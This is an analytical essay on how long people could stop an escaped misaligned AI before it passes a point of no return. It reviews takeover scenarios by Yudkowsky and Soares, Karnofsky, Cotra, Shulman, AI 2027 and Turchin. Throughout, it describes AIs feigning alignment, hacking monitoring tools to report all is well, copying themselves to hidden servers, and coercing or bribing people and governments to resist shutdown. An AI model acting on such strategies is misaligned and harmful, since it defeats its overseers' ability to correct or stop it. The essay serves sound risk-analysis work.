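# How long people could still stop an escaped AI

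## What counts as escape and as the point of no return

AI systems run on chips in data centers, and they depend on people to make the chips, generate the electricity and replace the parts that fail. Researchers who study loss of control, where nobody can direct or stop an AI system any longer, have asked how long this dependence would protect people if a system turned against them. Their answers range from days to decades, partly because they disagree about robots, factories and new technology, and partly because they are timing different events.

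Suppose a company trains a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The AI copies itself to rented servers in several other countries, where its developer cannot switch it off. It still depends on people's work. Crews run the power plants that supply those servers, technicians replace failed drives, and thousands of specialists run the factories that will make any new chips. If all these people stopped working, the AI would sooner or later stop too. How long would this dependence last, and could people lose the ability to use it to stop the AI before it ends?

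Here, an AI system escapes when it runs, or acts with lasting effect, outside the control of the people responsible for it. It can do this without leaving its company's servers. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AIs that exploit security holes in those servers and work for themselves there while appearing to work on the company's projects. An escape can also be less serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The window for stopping an escaped AI is the time between its escape and the point of no return, after which no human response could remove it from power, even if people still exist and resist.

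### Three endpoints

An AI "taking over" can mean that people can no longer find and delete it, that it holds power they cannot overturn even though they still do its physical work, or that it can survive without any people. These three events could happen years apart.

Getting beyond deletion looks like the easiest of them. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could recruit people to rent property and servers on its behalf, and that the authorities would struggle to notice anything wrong because the property would officially belong to those people. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that an AI under attack might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures relaxed. But a clone has no control over people while it is dormant, and Gruetzemacher's plan for such an incident begins with the infrastructure that an AI needs to operate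 at global scale, rather than with deletion. That infrastructure includes data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. (Robots matter only where they have replaced workers, since an AI with enough people working for it could manage without them for a time.) Governments would cut networks and deny computing capacity, and in the worst class of incident they would shut down power and industry and accept catastrophic damage to their own populations. The plan allows for the AI to survive all this, as long as it cannot act freely. People may therefore still be able to stop an AI that they cannot delete, but stopping it would do more damage the further it had spread.

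An AI could hold power that people cannot overturn while still depending on them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. People would do the work that robots would otherwise do, whether willingly, unknowingly or under threat. Their labor gives them leverage over the AI only if enough of them can stop working together, and an AI that controls communications, weapons or the government may be able to prevent that.

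Deliberate extinction does require independence if the AI is to survive it. Cotra observes that an AI that killed everyone while people still ran the power plants would destroy itself too. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people, but would need infrastructure that runs without people to rule a world that has none. Dependence on people restrains only an AI that needs to go on existing, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that some AIs might want a catastrophe for its own sake, for instance because their goal is to minimize something and they expect other systems to replace them.

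Definitions in the policy literature tend not to separate escape from the point of no return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as any scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher builds his scheme on the distinction between those two cases, since the first calls for an emergency plan and the second leaves only prevention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether people could recover control. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the one in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, includes the phrase "no clear path to regaining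 control."

Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale with three degrees: deviations that people can contain fairly easily, bounded loss of control that they can contain with difficulty, and strict loss of control, which is permanent (their example is human extinction). They set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. That leaves no obvious place for an AI that rules permanently over living people, the case on which the proposed endpoints differ most. Gruetzemacher allows for this case, because his "impossible" scenarios last indefinitely but need not end in extinction, and they include dystopias and the complete marginalization of humanity.

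### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" in January 2026 to replace the vaguer "artificial general intelligence". She means a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure supporting them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

The infrastructure is most of the definition. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them, presumably by operating large numbers of robots. To multiply, they could at first make their own code more efficient and fit more copies onto the hardware they had. Once those savings ran out they would have to:

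- mine high-purity quartz from the few specialized mines that yield it
- turn the quartz into silicon wafers
- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines
- put up the buildings that hold the chips
- build new power sources.

Over longer periods, Cotra also expects them to find substitutes for materials that run short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. She considers all this far beyond what AI systems could do when she wrote.

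The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running power plants through robots and still fail the test, because people had kept that job for themselves and too few robots existed when they died. Cotra adds that the AIs might find some creative way around the shortage. An AI population that relied on human labor until people died could therefore still pass, provided the machines it inherited kept running long enough for it to build the others it needed.

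Cotra treats full AI self-sufficiency as a late milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she proposes tracking how many people an AI population still needs and how much expertise they must have. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. At a million, an AI trying to seize power would need something like the cooperation of a country. At a few thousand or a few hundred, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. The number could also become hard to estimate as it falls, because Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research and robots do much of the work, and nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining humans are.

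An AI could pass the point of no return long before it became self-sufficient, or it could be self-sufficient and still lose a war with humans. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency assumes that humans are gone, so it doesn't account for their armies. The forum post on robotic infrastructure argues that a country building such infrastructure under AI rule would be most exposed to attack during construction, when others could see the work and strike before it was complete.

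### Decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return

The usual term for a winning position is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI can have this advantage before using it, so people might live for some time without knowing that an AI had already won.

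Members of an online reading group on the book argued in the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) about how large an advantage an AI would need to take over. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local rebels were responsible for much of their success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have such helpers too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

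The commenter who had raised the conquistadors also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another objected that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, and would have survived losing a few cities. The objection also applies to AI, because a weapon that nobody can match does not secure domination if the other side can survive the attack and rebuild. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, and may require a position safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

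The phrase "point of no return" has a wider meaning in its best-known use. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines it as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk." In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. In another, so much money depends on AI that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. No AI has escaped in any of these examples, yet by his definition it may already be too late. He adds that people may lose the ability to reduce the risk gradually, over several years.

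The narrower sense, in which the AI is in power and no human response can remove it, is the useful one for timing an escape. Kokotajlo's argument in *Against GDP* still bears on when that would happen. He argues that an unaligned AI can win without sending robot armies into the streets. It wins once it has neutralized its opposition, because its position then improves with time, and that opposition may be only a small group of researchers whom the authorities can learn to ignore. He compares this with European expansion. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, well before growth in world output picked up around 1850.

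Kokotajlo himself warns against leaning on the analogy, and his argument has a weakness. Authorities who have decided to trust an AI can change their minds, and that still matters as long as people run the power plants. Neutralizing the opposition ends people's chance to stop the AI only if the opposition stays neutralized until the AI no longer needs its goodwill. The argument does show that a boom in robots or output would be a poor warning sign, since it might come after the decisive events.

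### Calendar dates and elapsed time

Forecasts about self-sufficient AI usually give a year. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and Lee's median is fifty years. These forecasts start from the present and include everything that companies and governments will build even without an escape, so they don't measure how long people could still stop an escaped AI. That window starts at the escape and covers only what the AI still lacks on that day.

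As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an AI needs 100 million capable robots before it can do without people, and that the stock of robots doubles every year. If the AI escapes when there are 100,000 robots, the stock must grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings and so about ten years. If it escapes when there are 10 million, the stock must grow tenfold, which takes a little over three years. The AI's ability and the factories' speed are the same in both cases, but in the second, people had built more of the robots before the escape.

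| Robots at the moment of escape | Growth still needed | Time to self-sufficiency at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 times | about 10 years |
| 10 million | 10 times | about 3.3 years |

The calculation leaves out resistance, which could slow the AI, and political control, which could come much earlier. But deployment also shortens that route. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and to give them direct control of robots and weapons along the way. An AI that already operates military drones when it turns against its developers has less left to acquire. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once it became possible.

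Cautious deployment does not in every respect give people more time to stop an escaped AI. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs could in many ways be more dangerous, since a single escaped system could copy itself with little competition for server space. Gruetzemacher would try to gain time by keeping physical shutdown switches for energy systems under human control and making autonomous machines refuse commands that lack cryptographic authorization, so that an AI could not simply take over what people had built.

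A human response can matter only if detection, decision and execution together fit within the window, which opens at the escape even if nobody notices it. A response that takes six weeks is too slow against an AI that wins in ten days, but fast enough against one that needs ten years. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could outpace human decision-making. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, which need almost no decision time. Against an AI that adapts and fights back, he relies on deliberate escalation under political authority, so officials' decision time still counts. Execution also takes longer than shutting off the power and networks, because if governments restore them before eliminating the threat, the AI is back where it was before they acted.

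## The view that takeover takes days or weeks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made the best-known case that people would have almost no time to stop an escaped AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky wrote "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2022, and MIRI has since published an edited version. In 2025 he and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a website that answers readers' questions. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

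In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky writes that losing a conflict with such an AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". People would have longer than that second to stop the AI, because it would first prepare in secret, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how long the preparation would take. The hours, days and weeks in the online answers describe only how fast a new kind of machine could multiply once the first one works. Getting from that speed to a window of days or weeks takes further steps of argument.

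### Copies and thinking speed

The argument begins with how quickly AIs can be copied. It takes decades to raise and train a person, but a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. An AI population can therefore grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. In the online answer *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances (separately running copies) of OpenAI's GPT-5 were in use in August 2025, shortly after its release. They expect that if AIs ever become smart enough for a million copies to take over, that many will be running soon afterwards.

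Companies already copy models in this way every day, so this step is well supported. The number of copies depends on hardware, however. An AI that acts from inside its developer's data centers may have many copies running from the start, while one that has fled to rented or hacked servers can run only as many as the suitable machines there allow. Spreading out makes an AI harder to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch.

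In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another of the online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a superintelligence on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that rate, it would do 27 years of thinking in a day and about 190 in a week. A million copies can work on a million separate problems, but only speed helps when each thought depends on the one before it. The figure of 10,000 is a projection, but the argument would hold with a much lower one, since at 100 times human speed an AI would still do eight years of thinking in a month.

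Yudkowsky's example of fast learning is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The example shows how fast software can learn by practicing inside a computer. AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go, and losing a game did no harm. Someone developing a new material or machine doesn't know all the rules in advance and has to wait for each test to finish.

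### Borrowed machines

However fast it thinks, software needs physical equipment to act on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could use human industry "for however long it takes" to develop something better, rather than build its own from scratch. It could run on human computers, take control of industrial machines, have existing robots build better robot factories, or use existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. They note that humans started out naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilization, while a superintelligence would be smarter and would start with an industrial base.

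This argument is a good answer to the objection that an AI would need its own civilization before it could be dangerous. But it doesn't establish how long a takeover would take, since "however long it takes" could be three weeks or thirty years. Throughout that time, the AI relies on equipment that people own, operate and could shut down.

The LessWrong post *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that people will have to carry out an AI's experiments until it has built its new machinery. It predicts that they will be the AI's only means of acting on the physical world for a very long time. The AI would have other means if it also had robots or automated laboratories, but wherever it does use people, their pace limits it. For example, a technician who prepares samples without knowing the client is an AI still works at human speed, even if the AI thinks 10,000 times as fast.

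### A technology that skips industry

To stop relying on human industry within weeks, the AI would need a way of making things that grows far faster than mines, factories and robots do. Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines that could build other structures, and copies of themselves, atom by atom. In his sketch, the AI orders molecules from commercial laboratories and persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to combine them. They form a crude first factory, which builds better ones. Biotechnology might offer a similar route through engineered organisms.

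Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living things already prove that tiny factories can copy themselves quickly. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution produced them through small changes, nearly all of which had to be useful immediately, but an engineer can skip to designs that evolution could never reach. They draw on Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a book of calculations about machines built atom by atom, to describe what such designs might do. They conclude that a superintelligence with this technology could make tiny factories that double in number every hour.

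Doubling times this short make a takeover in days conceivable. A stock that doubles every *T* hours grows by a factor of *F* in *T* × log₂(*F*) hours. Growing from one gram to a billion tonnes is a factor of 10¹⁵, or about 50 doublings. That takes about two days at one doubling an hour, or seven weeks at one a day, as long as energy and raw materials hold out. The robots in the earlier example, doubling once a year, needed ten years to grow a thousandfold.

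Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a calculation by Robert Freitas, who works on the theory of medical nanotechnology. He found that microscopic machines running on sunlight and air could multiply enough to black out the sky in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that his assumptions err in both directions, so his result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They say the physical limit might be three hours or thirty days, and is "almost surely not three years."

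All these figures start from a single working machine, so they leave out the time an AI would need to design it, get someone to make it, and fix whatever went wrong.

### Thought and experiment

The window on this account is therefore roughly a sum:

window ≈ time to copy + time to develop the technology + time for it to multiply

Copying takes minutes, and multiplication takes hours to weeks if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how long the engineering between these two steps takes. They expect it to be short because they think the engineering is mostly a problem of thinking, and they doubt that testing has to take long. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could do the engineering that quickly.

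*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* takes the need for experiments seriously. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip on horseback, with two hours of riding and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes because the hour in the store has not changed.

If a project would take people *C* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks *s* times as fast would finish it in *E* + *C*/*s* years. Suppose people would need nine years of thinking and one year of experiments (these numbers are invented). At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking would take eight hours, but the project would still take a year. To finish in a month, the AI would have to cut the experiments to a twelfth of their length.

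Yudkowsky and Soares think it could do that, because thought can partly replace experiment. Old data may already contain the answer, or a simulation may supply it. The AI could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow one, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They say that general relativity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers did not need to wait for the test during the solar eclipse of 1919. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

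In these cases, clever people shortened research, but not to weeks. Einstein was explaining a planet that astronomers had long observed, whereas nobody has observations of a machine that has never existed. If the genome project mapped just over half of the genome in its final two years, its pace in those years was more than five times its earlier average. The whole project still took thirteen years, although a superintelligence might do much better.

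The argument lacks an independent estimate of the middle term. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by writers at the research organization Epoch AI, proposes producing one by choosing a technology, specifying how capable the AIs are, how many there are and what equipment they control, and then working out how long they would need. It says almost nobody is doing this.

### Striking only when sure of winning

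Finally, an AI that wants to win has a strong reason to seem friendly while people can still stop it. Yudkowsky expects it to show no sign of its real goals until it is nearly certain that it will win once it acts openly. People would then see at most a short struggle, and perhaps none.

This explains why a takeover could look instantaneous, but not how long the preparations would last. If anything, it weakens the case for the short estimate, because an AI that insists on near-certainty has a reason to wait and check its work. A post on the AI Impacts blog bases its main objection on this, arguing that an AI that cared about its future would first have to prove that it could run the power grid and make chips without people. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn each skill, which takes time. People are also much more likely to notice an AI making semiconductors than lying about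 its goals.

A reader of the post replied that its author had missed obvious ways around some of the obstacles because he had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. Molecular nanotechnology would be one way around the obstacles. If a new supply chain fitted on a laboratory bench, an AI could test it there without building a visible industry. The post's objection is therefore strong if the AI depends on ordinary factories, but much weaker if it already has the technology Yudkowsky describes.

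An AI might also have to act before it was ready. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer has an AI that could destroy the world, five others will have one too. An AI that waited too long could face a rival with different goals. This gives it a reason to act within a couple of years, but not within weeks unless rivals were that close behind.

### Why the estimate needs both a large lead and a shortcut

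The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers a brilliant AI in a world where molecular nanotechnology is impossible or takes decades. It argues that the AI would need robotic infrastructure on the scale of the whole world economy, along with hidden data centers able to survive retaliation, and that keeping all this secret could be difficult. The AI might still win quickly by gaining political power over the people who do the work, but it would go on needing them.

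If the technology is possible but the AI is only somewhat better than human researchers, or other AIs match it, the invention would take longer, and defenders could look for it and develop countermeasures. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological progress within a few years. If that century of progress took four years, a technology otherwise fifty years away would arrive in two. Governments would struggle to keep up, but this is still far too slow for a takeover in days or weeks.

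Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that one AI could get far enough ahead to take over because small improvements can have sudden effects. A little more uranium can turn a nuclear reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the Moon. AIs that build smarter AIs could cross a similar threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where such thresholds are.

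In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He guesses that it could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research. He calls this belief unusual and contrasts it with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. If he is right, an AI could gain an enormous lead before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it.

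But if an AI gained its lead that early, nobody would have given it factories, robots or weapons to run. Unless people had already built these for other AI systems, it would have fewer of them to take over and would depend even more on finding a shortcut.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

When critics ask how an AI would win, Yudkowsky has long answered with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, since foreseeing them would take a grandmaster's skill. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many of the next century's inventions. They offer nanotechnology as an illustration of how an AI might win, and expect that whatever a superintelligence actually did would be at least as decisive.

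The comparison with chess has some force as an argument about who would win, but it is much weaker as an argument about how long winning would take. A beginner knows roughly how long his game will last only because people have played millions of games of chess, and there is no such record of AI takeovers.

A better version of the argument does set an upper limit on the time. Suppose people know of a method that would work in ten years. A more capable AI could use that method or a faster one that nobody has thought of, so if it wants to be quick and nobody stops it, it would need at most ten years. The fact that no human can see how to do it in a month therefore doesn't show that no AI could. But the argument doesn't establish how likely it is that a one-month method exists. If the fastest method known to work is to build robots, the limit is however long that takes. The limit falls to weeks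 only if molecular nanotechnology is already known to work in weeks, which is the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky counts it because physical calculations show what such machines could do. Such calculations can reliably show what is possible without showing when it will happen. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit into a speck of dust. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly cite this as successful foresight. Yet by their own figures, more than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card was larger than Feynman's speck and held one fifty-seventh as much. A superintelligence would presumably have been quicker, but we can't work out from Feynman's calculation by how much.

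Its defenders reply that an AI needs only one method to work. If it has ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of working within a month, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. But if all ten have to wait for the same slow laboratory work, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could stay close to 10%.

An argument that relies on unknown methods is also hard to test. The company Mechanize has criticized the book's case as unfalsifiable, in an essay listed on the forum LessWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. This criticism applies more to the appeal to unforeseeable methods than to the rest of the case, because researchers can measure how much AI shortens laboratory work and observe whether one developer pulls far ahead of the others.

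Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that their argument doesn't need a fast takeover. They think AI abilities may well rise suddenly, but they believe people would lose to a superintelligence whether or not that happens. They also say that nanotechnology isn't critical to their book's argument, and they left it out of the book's takeover story. Lawfare's review of the book treats whether people would lose as an open question.

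## The view that AI gains control while people still do the work

An AI that finds no way to bypass ordinary industry will need human workers for a long time, but it might take power before it can replace them. Governments and company owners control work that they could never do themselves. They pay, persuade or threaten people to do it, and an AI could try the same. It would then rely on AI-directed human labor (physical work that people do on an AI's instructions). If this works, people could lose control within months of an escape, even if robots took many more years to replace human workers.

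### Winning by numbers

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that AIs could win without being any smarter than people. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had just finished training one could use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapts his figures from an earlier report by Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second to run:

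10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently, until there were billions of them.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Cold Takes essay, a reader objected that a company might spend nearly its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Another replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it worked. That seems right, but the number of copies is still very uncertain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast, describes a leading company running 300,000 copies of its best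 AI at about 50 times human speed. Those copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. They win because they are far more capable than people, so the story gives little support to the idea that numbers alone would be enough.

Three hundred million remote workers also can't refuel a reactor or guard a building. Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs' plans became obvious, people could attack the few places where most of the servers are. He thinks the AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could buy it for them, or a government might protect it in return for their help. The AIs could develop weapons there, or work with unsuspecting manufacturers to produce robots with hidden back doors. The headquarters wouldn't have to stay secret forever, because once the AIs had enough allies and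 destructive power, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky's case is much stronger if AIs everywhere take the same side. People who shut down their disloyal AIs would then lose much of their own industry and defense just when they needed it. His readers asked why AIs would cooperate, since even a small difference in goals might divide them. Karnofsky's essay does not settle this. The tentative answer in the discussion below it was that similarly trained AIs may well have more in common with each other than with people.

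Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a related doubt in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that a world with AIs capable of conquering it would also have much better defensive technology than we have now, and he objects to stories in which only one side gets "AI superpowers". This is a good objection as long as people have some AIs they can trust, but it fails if the AIs that run their defenses are helping the takeover.

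### Getting people to cooperate

Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, described how such a plot might go in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He points out that the tools people use to train, monitor and restrain an AI run on computers. If the AI can hack those computers, it can make the tools report that everything is fine, and its developers will keep giving it hardware and responsibility. They may also keep building robots and weapons for it. In that case, the takeover might consist of a largely automated army ignoring a human order.

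An AI that couldn't wait for all this would need helpers sooner. Shulman thinks it could steal enough money to hire people, though not enough to build a nation's army. It might do better by bargaining with countries that had fallen behind in AI, offering them advanced technology in exchange for workers, servers and protection. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would accept first.

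The AI could also make threats. Shulman argues that if it had a biological weapon able to kill most people, governments would think hard before bombing its servers, because they would be choosing between disaster now and promises that might turn out to be true. He expects that rival human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could do much of the subjugating, as Cortés's local allies did in Mexico. The AI would need fewer allies if it made each of them stronger. Shulman recalls that American forces in the two Iraq wars inflicted roughly 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed.

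None of this requires an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and Shulman says that people often resist persuasion. Kokotajlo and his co-writers go further, claiming that the story in *AI 2027* would make sense even if their AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the early steps, when officials only have to keep using a system that makes money and seems to work, but less so for the later ones, when generals hand over their weapons.

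### Three timelines

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses an AI called Agent-4 for research. In September 2027, Agent-4 is secretly working against its developers. It stays in the data center because it expects them to trust it to design its successor. By November it has produced Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. In December, Agent-5 is advising senior officials and could attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". The narrator says this was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

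Human labor is still essential for most of the next two years. During 2028 the American and Chinese governments set up special zones for new factories, and workers move there for the high salaries. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace treaty and merge into a single system. By the end of that year people have almost no useful work left. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

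The gaps between the dates matter more than the dates themselves. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for such AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in their story. At a fifth of the speed, the three months between September and December would become fifteen months.

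SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story of Sable, an AI in the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Sable works out its plan during a 16-hour overnight test, and its developer releases it to corporate customers days later. It steals a copy of itself and finds computers where it can run unmonitored. It spends two months gathering money, helpers and access to laboratories, and after another three months it starts sabotaging rival AI projects.

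Sable then causes a pandemic that gives people cancer. It still needs people to keep its infrastructure running, so it uses a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Only Sable can design the individual cures, so people devote every suitable chip in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories start making humanoid robots about a year later. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable becomes superintelligent and develops its first nanotechnology in about a week.

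The best-known advocates of a very fast takeover wrote a story in which an AI, Sable, depends on people for about three years. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that they wanted a plausible story that was easy to write, and that the true future will be stranger, so the story's durations are poor evidence of how long a takeover would take. The story does show that their argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology arriving first, since Sable has already won by the time it gets any.

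Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario that excludes both nanotechnology and vastly superhuman intelligence. The AI first takes over one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician or through a staged coup. It governs through human puppets because nobody would knowingly accept an AI ruler. Then it has robots build more robots, which Turchin thinks might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Finally, it attacks the other countries. Turchin doesn't say how long the initial takeover or the final attack would take.

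One year looks very short for the second step. Turchin says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AIs with the industries of both the United States and China need about two years to make human workers obsolete, and a fully autonomous robot economy would take about a year to double. At that speed, Turchin's weaker AI, working in a single country, would double its robot economy only once in the year.

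| Stage | Agent-4 and Agent-5 | Sable | Turchin's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | September to November 2027 | Days after the overnight test | No date |
| People lose control | After December 2027 | Probably 6 to 12 months after escape | One country first, no duration |
| Robots replace workers | By late 2029 | Starts about 2 years after escape | About 1 year after taking the country |
| Mass killing | Mid-2030 | From the pandemic onward | After the robots are ready |

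The table's estimate of 6 to 12 months for Sable is an inference, because the study guide doesn't identify a point of no return. Before the pandemic, people could have switched Sable off if they had known about it. Afterward, switching it off would have meant giving up the cures.

*AI 2027* may also place the last chance to stop Agent-5 too early. In January 2028 very few robots exist and people still run the power plants, so they could presumably shut Agent-5 down if they all decided to. *AI 2027* seems to assume that nobody would make that decision, because the officials who could make it trust the AI. That is a political prediction, and officials can change their minds. The point of no return therefore probably comes later, after the armed forces have come to rely on Agent-5 and the robots have multiplied. That would give people one or two years to stop it, instead of about three months.

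### How many people the AI would need

How easily an AI could rule through people depends partly on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether that number could ever fall to a few thousand, whom an AI might bribe or threaten. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly everything and a few thousand people filling the gaps, just as workers in highly automated factories still pick things up and put them down.

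Lee thinks the gaps in what robots can do are too many and too far apart for a small number of people to fill. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl through tight spaces to connect them. Even if a robot does 99% of a job, a person has to be on site for the rest, even if the site is a mine in Chile. He also expects companies to keep pairing simple, cheap robots with people, since that costs less than building a robot that can do everything. He adds that if an AI needed only a thousand people, it could use a thousand unreliable robots instead and keep repairing them.

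His argument is convincing about how much labor an AI would need, but less convincing about how hard that labor would be to obtain. The mine in Chile already sells to customers its workers have never met. An AI with money could buy the copper through an ordinary trading company, and the miners would have no reason to refuse. It would need to control the miners only if they or their government found out who the customer was and stopped selling.

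The number of people an AI needs can also mislead if it leaves out skill. An AI that needs 10 million people can replace anyone who quits if it can teach any healthy adult to do the work through an earpiece. If it needs only 500 people, but they are the only ones who can repair a certain machine, a few dozen resignations could be a serious problem. Those 500 would be easier to watch and threaten, but each could do the AI more harm by refusing to work.

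Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. He doesn't think people would accept it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

### Hiding and waiting

An AI could keep people from losing patience with its rule by hiding that it was in charge. But an entire industry would be hard to hide, and Turchin warns that other countries might attack it before it was finished. Building it underground would help conceal it but would rule out solar power.

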